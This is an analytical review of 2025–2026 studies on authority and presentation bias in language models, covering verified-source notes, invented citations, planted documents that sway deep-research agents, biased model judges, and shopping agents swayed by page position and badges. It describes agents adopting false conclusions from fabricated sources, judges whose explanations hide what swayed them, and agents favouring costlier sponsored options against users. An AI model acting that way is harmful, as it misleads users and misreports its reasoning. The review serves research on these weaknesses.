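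Newer models seem to treat users and outside sources differently. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models trivia questions with a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". They counted how often each model switched to that answer on questions it had answered correctly without the note. Grok 4.20 switched 87.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 44.7% and the five open models between 44.9% and 82.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched 0.6% of the time, although the researchers could extract an answer from only 77% of its responses.

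Kumar and Chopra also attributed the wrong answer to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. Grok's rate of wrong answers rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 79.6 points when the answer was attributed to the verified source. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 3.1 points with the user and rose by 34.5 with the source. They point out that developers now train models not to give in to users, and that this training doesn't necessarily carry over to sources.

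GPT-5.4 answered about 92% of the questions correctly on its own. By the calculation above, it should have switched only for a source more reliable than that. The word "verified" implies such a source, and a company that connects a model to a checked database wants the model to follow it. But anyone can write "verified" on a web page. In the five open models, hedged wording produced the fewest switches and "verified" the most, so the models responded to how certain the note sounded.

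None of these experiments gave the model the endorser's track record. Stating an accuracy of 80% in some prompts and 95% in others would show whether a model defers by the right amount.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it raised deference by up to 9.9 percentage points. Part of a measured authority effect can therefore be an order effect.

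### Steering a model away from experts

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. Adding or subtracting that direction while the model runs is called *steering*.

Mammen and colleagues looked for a direction in the models' activations that represents expertise. They wrote correct answers to about 30 questions per field, each in four styles ranging from an expert's precise language to a beginner's casual language, and mentioned no titles. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activations for the least expert style from those for the most expert one. When they subtracted this direction from the activations of models reading a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer, accuracy recovered towards its original level, though they show this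 in a graph without giving numbers. Adding the direction made endorsers with little expertise more persuasive.

The July follow-up casts doubt on how general this remedy is. Joswin and colleagues recorded how a physician's hint changed the model's activations on each question. Adding a question's own change to the model, without the hint, reproduced 63% to 82% of the switches. Adding the average change over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random direction. This is not very surprising, because the hints pointed to different letters and averaging loses that information. In a more telling test, they kept a first-year student's hint in the prompt and added the average difference in activations between the physician's and the student's hints, which also had almost no effect. They conclude that a simple vector can't fix the problem.

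Kumar and Chopra had more success in September. They compared the models' activations with and without a verified-source note, then removed the direction of the difference. In Qwen3.5, agreement with the wrong source on trivia dropped from 42.7% to 5.2%. In three other models it fell from 60–83% to 44–64%, and in Gemma 4 it hardly changed. Steering can therefore work, but how well depends greatly on the model and on how researchers find the direction. They found no loss of accuracy on two general tests, but the samples were so small that they could have missed a loss of 6 to 14 points.

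It is less clear that steering is a good idea. Neither team reports whether a steered model still benefits from correct endorsements. If steering made DeepSeek-R1 ignore physicians completely, its accuracy would rise 35.6 points when they are wrong and fall 38.1 points when they are right. Since physicians are usually right, its overall accuracy would fall.

### Citations for true and false claims

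Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, used citations to publications in place of expert endorsements. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts built from claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Half of the claims are true and half are false. The citation attached to each claim is real or invented and gives an author, a publication and a year. The researchers also tested every claim without a citation.

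Here, a model "hallucinates" if it accepts a false claim or denies a true one, whether or not it makes anything up. Another model, Qwen3-8B, was given the correct label for each claim and classified the answers. The table shows the hallucination rate for true claims with an invented citation, the increase over true claims without a citation, and the effect of invented citations on false claims.

| Model | True claims, invented citation | Rise (pp) | Hallucinations on false claims |
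| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | About the same |

I think Khurana and colleagues are wrong to attribute the drop in accepted true claims to pressure from authority. The citation supports the claim, so a model that deferred to it would accept more true claims. The three models with the largest drops also accepted fewer false claims when these came with a citation. The simplest explanation is that the citation made these models less likely to accept claims, whether true or false. Only the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini accepted more false claims with a citation, as one would expect from deference, and the increases were under five percentage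 points.

Some suspicion is understandable, since half of the invented citations came from a different field than the claim. But a model that spots a dubious source should question it and still confirm a claim it knows to be true. The worst results were on general knowledge, where Llama and Claude hallucinated on about 77% of true claims with invented citations. Real citations also raised the hallucination rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.8 to 15.6 points. Qwen3-8B, which labelled the answers, also saw details of the source and could have marked down an answer for repeating an invented one, so this may account for part of the rise.

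### Why the doctor's rank matters and the journal's doesn't

AuthorityBench also sorted publications into four levels of prestige. The hallucination rate for invented citations differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points between levels, with no steady trend in any model. A paper in a leading journal had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal, whereas a physician had a far greater effect than a student.

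These results conflict less than they seem to. Mammen and colleagues measured whether a model moves towards the endorsed answer. The prestige comparison measures hallucination rates and appears to pool true and false claims. If a famous journal made a model more willing to believe both, the model would deny fewer true claims and accept more false ones. These changes would partly cancel in the pooled rate, so a flat rate doesn't rule out an effect of prestige on belief.

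The scales also differ, since a first-year student is a beginner but even a low-ranked journal publishes work by professionals. The phrase "board-certified physician" describes the person's standing directly, while a journal's reputation can affect a model's answer only if the model has learned it. A fairer comparison would use the same exam questions and vary whether a person or a journal endorses the wrong option.

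### Institutions in deep-research reports

Deep-research agents search the web, read many sources and write a report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far such agents trust documents from important-sounding institutions. For each of 100 research tasks, they made up a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. One conclusion was that a chemistry program had a new feature that solved a known problem, when no such feature existed.

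The documents' apparent publishers ranged from a leading institute, such as the "MIT Quantum Simulation Center", to a hobby forum. The writing model was instructed to change only the publisher's name and web address between levels and to keep the quality of the writing the same. The style varied separately. The table shows how often the final report endorsed the false conclusion as its own. The open systems are two research programs, each paired with three language models.

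| Publisher and style | Six open systems, average | Gemini Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High authority, research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, research paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, research paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

No report by the open systems reached the false conclusion without the planted documents. With them, the institution clearly mattered, mostly between the medium and low levels. This fits the idea that models respond to large, obvious differences in standing. In the open systems, the style of the document mattered even more. Gemini's 8% may be partly because a formal research paper published by a hobby forum is suspicious in itself.

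Deference is harder to defend here than in the exam questions, because the agents could check the documents. When asked to verify them, five models with web search had identified every one as misleading, but the agents mostly failed to check them while writing their reports. When Zhu and colleagues told one of the open systems to verify important claims, its adoption rate fell from between 60% and 76%, depending on the model, to between 37% and 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to between 20% and 58%. Using both lowered it to 15% with one model but left it at 62% with another.

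The documents' position in the search results hardly affected the adoption rate, but their timing did. The rate averaged 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, and 40.5% when they were in the first search results. An agent that sees a false claim early has more opportunity to find evidence against it.

### Invented references in model judging

Answers given to model judges can also contain authority cues, such as references at the end. In 2024, Guiming Chen and colleagues found that fake references swayed both model and human judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) turned this into a standard test in which a model invents a plausible book, with an author, year and page number, as the source for an answer.

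Early results were mixed. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that adding references, including genuine ones from reputable sources, did not raise the scores GPT-4o-mini gave. The model often called the references unnecessary and lowered the score.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the 2024 test in October with newer language models as judges. Not counting changes expected by chance, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by the 2026 models, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from 2024. The 2026 models' rate is far below that of the summary judges described earlier, perhaps because these pairs were less evenly matched. But the newer judges reacted to invented citations as strongly as the older ones.

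Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight decision models, including Jev, and found that they were less likely to choose an answer when it had an invented citation. The typical model picked the better answer 66% of the time without citations, 81% when the worse answer had the citation and 41% when the better answer had it. The original test put citations only on the worse answer, where this bias looks like good judgement.

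The judges may be right to penalise these citations, since some were absurd. One answer, about a young bird leaving its nest, came with an invented quotation from Nelson Mandela. A test with real, relevant references would show whether judges penalise only bad citations or all citations.

Users can't rely on a language model's explanations of its judgements to reveal the authority effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), language models acting as judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked those labelled as a language model's lower still. The share of their explanations that mentioned the label was usually zero and at most about 2%.

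Letting a judge check the facts doesn't always help either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that could inspect a database after an AI agent had moved its contents. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the one that had also received a false assessment from an "expert" still judged that the agent had failed.

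## Eight products on a mock shopping page: position and badges

A shop can endorse a product too, by giving it a badge such as "Overall Pick". Allouah and colleagues built a mock shopping site called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator) to measure how much a badge or a better position on the page sways a buyer agent. They control everything the agent sees on the site. They published the study in August 2025 and revised it that December. Its most detailed results are for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

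### The page and what changes on it

In the task described earlier, the agent gets a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the cart for a shopper with no particular requirements. Its instructions are to judge what would suit a typical person and to explain its reasoning before choosing.

The researchers used eight kinds of product: washing machines, fitness watches, toothpaste, toilet paper, staplers, mousepads, office lamps and covers for the iPhone 16 Pro. For each kind they took eight real products from Amazon. In the main experiment, each model saw nearly 4,000 pages. For every page the researchers

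- shuffled the eight products
- multiplied each price by a random factor, usually between 0.74 and 1.35
- moved each rating up or down by at most 80% of its distance from five stars, so that 4.5 could become anything from 4.1 to 4.9
- multiplied each number of reviews by a random factor, usually between 0.37 and 2.7
- marked one to four products "Sponsored", another "Overall Pick", and one of the rest as nearly sold out.

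Badges are assigned at random, so products with badges are no better on average than those without. If the models choose them more often, the badge must be the reason.

### The best place on the page

Allouah and colleagues fitted the logit choice rule to these choices. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's utility. Compared with the fourth column, the first lowers utility by 0.297, the second raises it by 0.557, and the third raises it by 0.416.

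Take eight identical products, so that only their places differ. The one at the bottom right has a utility of 0 and therefore a weight of exp(0) = 1. At the top left the weight is exp(1.224 − 0.297) = 2.53, and in the top row's second column it is exp(1.224 + 0.557) = 5.94. The eight weights add up to 22.0, which gives these choice rates:

- bottom right: 1 / 22.0 = 4.5%
- top left: 2.53 / 22.0 = 11.5%
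- top row, second column: 5.94 / 22.0 = 27%

Without a position effect, each product would get 12.5%. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
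| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

All three models favour the top row, which gets 77% of Claude's choices, 74% of GPT-4.1's and 59% of Gemini's. (*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* attributes the 77% to all three, which greatly overstates the effect for Gemini.) Across columns, GPT-4.1 favours the left, Claude the centre and Gemini the right, according to a summary by Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work. GPT-4.1 chooses the top left corner far more often than any other position, but Claude chooses it less often than an even split would give, so the corner's value to a seller depends on which model is shopping.

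Allouah and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They report that position effects still differed between models, that a "Sponsored" label still reduced a product's chances of being chosen, and that the platform's own badge still increased them.

### "Overall Pick" and "Sponsored"

Suppose an agent would choose a product 10% of the time without a badge. The table shows its choice rate with one.

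| Badge | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Labelling a product as nearly sold out had no clear effect on Claude's or GPT-4.1's choices and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose it. Invented scarcity also did little to help the skincare brands in Chu and Hou's experiment.

Even if a "Sponsored" label makes an agent less likely to choose a product, advertising can still increase how often the agent buys it, because an advertiser usually gets a better position along with the label. If a product in the bottom row is chosen 10% of the time, moving it to the top row with the label raises that to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini it only reaches 11%, because the row affects that model's choices less.

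Agents don't always count sponsorship against an option, either. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a study from Princeton and the University of Washington in which 23 models helped to book flights. Fifteen of them favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. That study was designed to set the user's interests against the platform's, whereas the agent in ACES works only for the shopper, and "Sponsored" is just one more label on the page. This difference in whom the agent works for may matter more than how it interprets the label.

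### What position and badges are worth in money

Since price is in the fitted model as well, the researchers can ask how much more a seller could charge for a product with a badge without losing customers. The badge adds some utility, and a higher price takes it away again. The two cancel when the price rises by the factor

exp(badge coefficient / size of the price coefficient).

For Claude, the price multiple that cancels the "Overall Pick" badge is exp(1.060 / 1.623) = 1.92, so a $10 tube of toothpaste is as likely to be chosen at $19.20 with the badge as at $10 without it. The table from Allouah and colleagues gives the price change that cancels the badge and each of four other changes.

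| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row instead of bottom | +112.6% | +91.2% | +17.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92.2% | +64.5% | +137.8% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35.4% | +67.3% | +27.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19.4% | +37.4% | +17.2% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8.0% | −14.3% | −11.3% |

The largest of these figures are the least certain. Only about one price in 40 in the experiment was more than 80% above the original, so a figure of 92% or 138% depends heavily on the assumption that the models' response to price follows the same curve at such large increases. Position and badges still clearly matter a lot compared with price.

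The platform's badge carried no information in the experiment, though the models couldn't know that. On a real site it might, because a platform knows which products customers return or complain about, and little of that appears on a page of search results. But the platform also has interests that could make its badge less trustworthy. In the market that Guo and colleagues model, it earns commission on the products it hosts and nothing when the customer buys from an outside seller. If the commission is a percentage of the price, the platform also has a reason to put the badge on the more expensive of two good products.

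Suppose one in ten $20 lamps is faulty, but only one in fifty of those with the badge. A buyer who would lose the whole $20 on a faulty lamp should pay up to $1.60 extra for the badge, or 8% of the price. Claude's 92% comes to more than $18. The badge might also go to lamps that are better in other ways, but the page already shows the rating and reviews, so the badge should count only for what it adds to them. To justify paying nearly double, it would have to predict a very large difference in quality.

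### When one product is plainly the best

The main experiment has no right answers, because a cheaper lamp with a lower rating may or may not be the better buy. In simpler tests, the researchers made all eight products identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. The table shows how often each model failed to choose the better product. Random picking would fail 87.5% of the time.

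| Model | 1% cheaper | 10% cheaper | 0.1 stars higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models generally did better, though Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the higher-rated product about four times as often as its predecessor. The models also did well when the shopper named a budget, a colour or a brand that only one product matched. Four of the seven made no mistakes on those requests, and the highest error rate among the three main models was Claude Sonnet 4's 3.8% on colours.

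The models' explanations for their misses fell into three groups. In some, the model treated the eight products as identical, apparently because it had not detected a small difference in the screenshot. In others, it named the best product and then chose another without giving a reason. In the rest, it gave a reason for rejecting the best product, for example that the low price might be a display error or that the most common price was safer. These explanations may not be the real causes, since model judges hardly ever mention the labels that sway them.

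The tests also show that the fitted choice model underestimates the effect of a higher rating when products are otherwise identical. Its coefficients predict that an extra 0.1 stars would raise a product's share on such a page from 12.5% to about 18% with Claude and 23% with GPT-4.1, but Claude chose that product 71% of the time and GPT-4.1 85%. The coefficients come from pages on which everything varies at once, and a difference evidently counts for far more when it is the only one. Famous brands showed the same pattern, winning every tie but rarely winning otherwise.

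The fitted model is therefore a poor guide to near-ties, and the example of eight identical products is the extreme case. The 4.5% and 27% in that example are calculated from the coefficients, not measured on such a page. When the products don't differ, a real agent might well favour certain positions even more strongly than the model predicts.

### The same products as a text list

The models saw the page as a screenshot, so the position bias could come from how they read images. To check, the researchers gave the models the same products as a plain text list, similar to what a shop might send directly to an agent. They call this the "headless" version.

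Position still affected the models' choices. If all the products were identical, Claude's coefficients imply that it would choose the first on the list 30% of the time and the last 4%. GPT-4.1 would also choose the first most often, at 27%, and the other seven about equally often. Gemini would choose the third most often, at 22%, but its estimates are rougher because the researchers ran only a fifth as many trials with it, owing to its slowness.

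The platform's badge became much more powerful. It raised a 10% choice rate to 58.4% with Claude, 55.6% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini. The "Sponsored" label lowered the same 10% rate to 5.4% with Claude and 1.8% with GPT-4.1, and had no clear effect on Gemini. The label reduced GPT-4.1's choice rate by more than first place on the list raised it, so an advert at the top would be chosen less often than an unlabelled product at the bottom.

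Badges probably matter more in text because the list states them outright, as fields marked true or false, while in a screenshot they are small pieces of text among many others. Claude and GPT-4.1 also responded more strongly to price, ratings and reviews in the list. But the screenshot prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning before choosing, while the list prompt required the product's number first and a brief reason afterwards, so the model could not think in writing before it decided. Because the prompt and the format changed together, their effects can't be separated.

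Pictures can also strengthen position bias. In the tests in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, position almost completely determined the choice when the agents saw images.

### Telling the agent to ignore position

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore position. In September 2025, Allouah and colleagues repeated the screenshot experiment with an extra instruction not to be influenced by a product's position and to consider only its description, price, rating, reviews and "perhaps tags". A third version also said that the user was price sensitive. The table shows the share of choices that the top row would get if all eight products were identical. A model with no preference for either row would give it 50%.

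| Model | Original prompt | "Ignore position" | Also price sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 45% |

The instruction to ignore position reduced the bias only slightly. The paper describes the change as statistically significant only for Gemini, but by its standard errors Claude's drop is significant too. Most of the bias also remained with the text list. Claude's preference for the first product hardly changed, and GPT-4.1's fell by about a third.

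The sentence about price had a much larger effect. It made the models three to six times as sensitive to price, so a place in the top row made up for a much smaller price difference. With the original prompt, Claude would have accepted a 105% higher price for a product in the top row rather than the bottom one. With the added sentence, this fell to 11%, and for GPT-4.1 it fell from 97% to 7%. Gemini came to prefer the bottom row slightly. The "Overall Pick" badge no longer had a measurable effect on Claude or GPT-4.1, and it lost most of its effect on Gemini.

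So telling an agent what the user wants seems to work better than telling it which bias to avoid. This makes sense if the agent relies on position and badges mainly when it doesn't know what the shopper cares about, since the original request doesn't include that information. However, telling the agent that price matters only helps people who care about price. The weight on ratings fell by 45% to 75%, so someone who wanted a durable washing machine would be worse off giving that instruction.

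Allouah and colleagues left reasoning models out of these tests because those models respond slowly. Wadi and Ma (2026) later found that position affected the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort.

### A new version of the same model

While the researchers were writing the paper, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the final Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reran part of the study with the final version, keeping the same products and prices and shuffling only the positions. The Preview's slight preference for the bottom row changed to a clear preference for the top row, whose share for identical products rose from 48% to 64%.

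The products' own shares also moved, even though nothing about the products had changed. A Sunmory replaced a Torchstar as the most popular lamp, and Angel Soft replaced Cottonelle as the most popular toilet paper. A Fitbit Versa watch lost 25.1 percentage points and a Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6. A seller would see a sudden, sharp drop in demand with no cause on the page or among its competitors.

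A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Between early August and late September, the final Gemini 2.5 Flash developed a stronger bias towards the top row, with the coefficient rising from 0.344 to 0.659. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 changed very little over the same weeks. A measurement of position bias therefore applies to a particular version and date, and a shop that rearranges its page to suit one version may have to do so again after the next update.

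### Titles rewritten for AI buyers

Sellers can change what a shopping agent reads on their page, though they can't choose which agent visits. To find out how much this helps, the researchers picked one product at random in each category from those that had sold at least once. They gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the page, a list of the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and asked it for a title that would appeal more to an AI buyer. They told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The buyer agents then shopped 200 times with the old title and 200 times with the new one.

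On average, the new title raised the product's share by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of category and model, but the gains in the rest were large, up to 23.6 points for an iPhone cover with Gemini as the buyer.

One of the winners was an Aothia desk mat. Its old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and put "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" later. The new title called the mat large and moved both features towards the front. GPT-4.1 then chose the mat 21.8 points more often. Claude chose it 5.3 points more often and Gemini 2.0, though the Gemini gain could be chance.

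It is hard to say whether such a gain is bad for the shopper. If the old title made it unclear that the mat is waterproof, a clearer one helps the agent choose well. If the agent gives more weight to whatever comes first in a title, this is another order effect, within the title instead of across the page. Monaco and colleagues found that better wording alone hardly changed a page's rank, but the ACES test changed the order and the wording together. It also let only one seller rewrite its title. If all eight did the same, they could not all gain, because shares add up to 100%. Chu and Hou's invented brands lost nearly all the benefit of a clinical claim once every rival made it too.

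### What the experiment leaves out

ACES tests one step of shopping. The agent sees a single page and never scrolls, opens a product's own page, reads a review or goes back to compare. It also has no information about the user's past purchases. Allouah and colleagues list all of these as limitations. They could matter a good deal for position bias. An agent that opens several product pages has more information than eight small pictures provide, but it might open only the pages of products in the top row.

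The choice model also assumes that being in the top row changes a product's appeal by the same amount for toothpaste as for washing machines, and for a bargain as for an overpriced product. Because it uses the logit rule, it has no term that could detect decoy effects. Some pages might contain them, since random prices and ratings must sometimes have made one product more expensive and lower-rated than a similar one beside it.

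The study also didn't have people shop on the same pages. The researchers note that people, too, favour highly ranked products and respond to badges, and that the agents' sensitivity to price is close to estimates for human shoppers. But the findings about people come from other shops, products and methods, so they don't show whether an agent would choose better or worse than the person it shops for.

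## The same purchases made by agents and by people

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Manuel Cherep and colleagues used the ABxLab software to compare how agents and people choose from the same products. They report that agents are often three to ten times as susceptible as people to prices, ratings, order and persuasive sentences. Their figures support this for ratings but not for persuasive sentences, which had less effect on nine of the 17 models than on people under the same conditions.

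### Two tabs and ten sentences

ABxLab is software that sits between a website and the agent. When the agent opens a page, ABxLab fetches it, changes the price or inserts a sentence, and passes on the edited version. This study used a mock shop that other researchers had built for testing web agents.

The agent starts with two product pages open in separate browser tabs and has to add "the best product" to the cart within ten actions. It reads only the text of the pages, not the pictures, and sees only the active tab, so it takes notes on one product before looking at the other.

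The researchers wrote ten cue sentences to go under a product's title:

- Experts recommend the product, or it is the top pick of Wirecutter, a well-known review site.
- It is a best seller, or more than 50,000 customers have bought it.
- It is available only for the next hour, or it is a limited edition.
- A newer version exists, or the buyer can't return it.
- It ships free, or the buyer gets a second one free.

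They counted the two unfavourable sentences, about the newer version and returns, as cues for the other product.

Each of 50 product pairs appeared with each sentence on the first product, on the second and on neither, which makes 1,500 trials. Every model went through these trials in three conditions:

- *Original*: the two products come from the same category, their ratings are at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale, and the dearer one costs at most 50% more.
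- *Matched ratings*: new pairs, in which both products have the same rating.
- *Matched ratings and prices*: the same pairs as in the second condition, but the software also makes the prices equal.

For 17 models this comes to 76,500 trials, and smaller experiments bring the total above 80,000.

The study reports each effect as the difference between two choice rates. If an agent picks the cheaper product 60% of the time and the more expensive one 40%, other things being equal, the effect of price is 20 percentage points. If the agent always picks the cheaper one, the effect is 100 points.

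### Ratings, then prices, then cues

The table gives the effects for eight of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Higher rating, original | Lower price, original | Lower price, ratings matched | Cue, original | Cue, ratings matched | Cue, both matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
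| GPT-5 Mini | 73.8 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 8.8 | 18.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 61.7 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

In most models the rating had the largest effect. When the ratings were equal, price usually mattered most, and Llama 4 Maverick then bought the cheaper product about 97% of the time. When the prices were equal too, the cue sentences had a much larger effect. The researchers describe this as a hierarchy, in which a model uses the next attribute only if the one before it doesn't decide the choice. Claude Sonnet 4 fits this description poorly, since it responded strongly to cues even when the ratings differed, and its response to price did not grow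 when they were equal. The product pairs also changed between the first two conditions, so the differences in results may not be due to the ratings alone.

Equalising the prices also showed that the models had preferred the cheaper products for their price and not for some other reason, such as simpler features. At equal prices, none of the 17 models significantly preferred those products.

The Wirecutter sentence had the largest average effect across the models in all three conditions, followed by the free second item and "best seller". It decided nearly every choice made by the models most sensitive to cues. As with the invented clinical trial for skincare, the agent had no evidence that the claim was true.

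Several of the other sentences describe the deal, and a sensible shopper would respond to them. Free shipping saves money, and the right to return a faulty camera has some value. The offer of a free second item is more doubtful, because few people need two projectors. In the original pairs, it still had an effect of 37 percentage points on durable goods, against 42 on consumables such as cheese and cookies, a small difference given how much more useful a second packet of cookies is. The average cue effect therefore includes both justified and unjustified responses.

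### The first tab and the second

The effect of order is positive when a model favours the product it viewed first and negative when it favours the second.

| Model | Original | Ratings matched | Both matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +23.1 | −3.2 | +8.5 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.3 | −18.6 | −43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
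| GPT-4o Mini | −21.1 | −29.3 | −50.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |

GPT-4.1 Nano bought the first product it saw about 95% of the time, so ratings, prices and cues had almost no effect on it. Some models in the study committed to a product after very little exploration, and GPT-4.1 Nano may often have bought before opening the other tab.

With the original pairs, order significantly affected only four of the 17 models. With matched ratings, 12 models significantly favoured the second product, and the same 12 did so when prices also matched. With both matched, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the second product about 74% of the time. Order mattered most when the products were otherwise similar, which was also true for the model judges.

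The layout of the task may explain part of this. An agent that has just read the second page can buy that product immediately, but it has to switch back to buy the first. Its instructions were to avoid unnecessary actions, which favors the second product when the two seem equally good. The agents also always viewed the right-hand tab first and the left-hand tab second, so a preference for the second product could be a preference for the left. Starting some agents on the left, or making them return to a neutral page before buying, would separate these explanations.

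A small check with 20 sets of three products suggests that the order effect also depends on the number of options. All six models in that check were less likely to choose the first product in the list, including GPT-5, which had favoured the first product in the original pairs.

### When a higher rating deserves to win

The user in this experiment asks for the best product without mentioning money or taste, and the rating is one of the few signs of quality on the page. The researchers still treat the models' response to ratings as a bias.

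A better reason for concern is that the agents may follow very small or unreliable differences. One of the headphones in the study had a rating of 70% from two reviews. If that means an average of 3.5 stars, a single new five-star review would raise it to 80%, and a single one-star review would lower it to 53%. One customer could therefore move the rating by at least the largest gap between the products in any original pair. A careful shopper would give such a rating little weight, especially if the other product were a third cheaper.

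The study did not vary the number of reviews, so it can't show whether the agents took this into account. In the tests by Allouah and colleagues, models did prefer products with more reviews, but that preference doesn't show whether they trust a rating more when it comes from more people.

In tests with price differences of various sizes, once one product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further added little to its chance of being chosen. Giving little weight to the size of the saving is sensible when the products are equally good, but it is a mistake when the cheaper one is worse, because a 50% saving justifies a larger loss of quality than a 5% saving does.

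### Three to ten times more susceptible?

For comparison, 30 people recruited online each chose between two products 50 times, together covering all 1,500 trials with the original pairs. Only the cues had a statistically significant effect on their choices.

This table compares people with the models in the same condition. The median is the middle value among the 17 models. For order effects, it ignores which product a model favoured.

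| Effect | People | Median model | Models with at least three times people's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | 4.0 pp | 10.0 pp | 7 of 17 |
| Higher rating | 5.0 pp | 48.8 pp | 15 of 17 |
| Lower price | 9.4 pp | 24.2 pp | 7 of 17 |
| Cue | 9.9 pp | 8.8 pp | 5 of 17 |

The claim that these effects are three to ten times as large in models as in people holds well for ratings, less well for price and order, and not for the typical model's response to cues. The effect of cues on Claude Sonnet 4 (37.2 percentage points) is nearly four times the effect on people, while the effects on o3 (7.7 points) and GPT-5 Mini (8.8 points) are slightly smaller than the effect on people.

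With the original pairs, GPT-4o's cue effect was 30.7 pp, about three times the effect in people. When ratings and prices were matched, its effect was 62.1 pp, more than six times the human figure. But people never saw the matched pairs, and they too might rely more on a "best seller" label when the ratings and prices are the same.

The human figures are also imprecise. The estimated effect of price on people, 9.4 pp, is not significant, so its margin of error is roughly as large as the estimate or larger, and the true effect could be close to zero or close to 20 pp. The effect of ratings could likewise be 10 pp instead of 5, which would make the median model about five times as sensitive to ratings as people, rather than ten. Other studies have found stronger order effects in people, including one the paper cites in which people choosing between two items favoured the first by around 30%.

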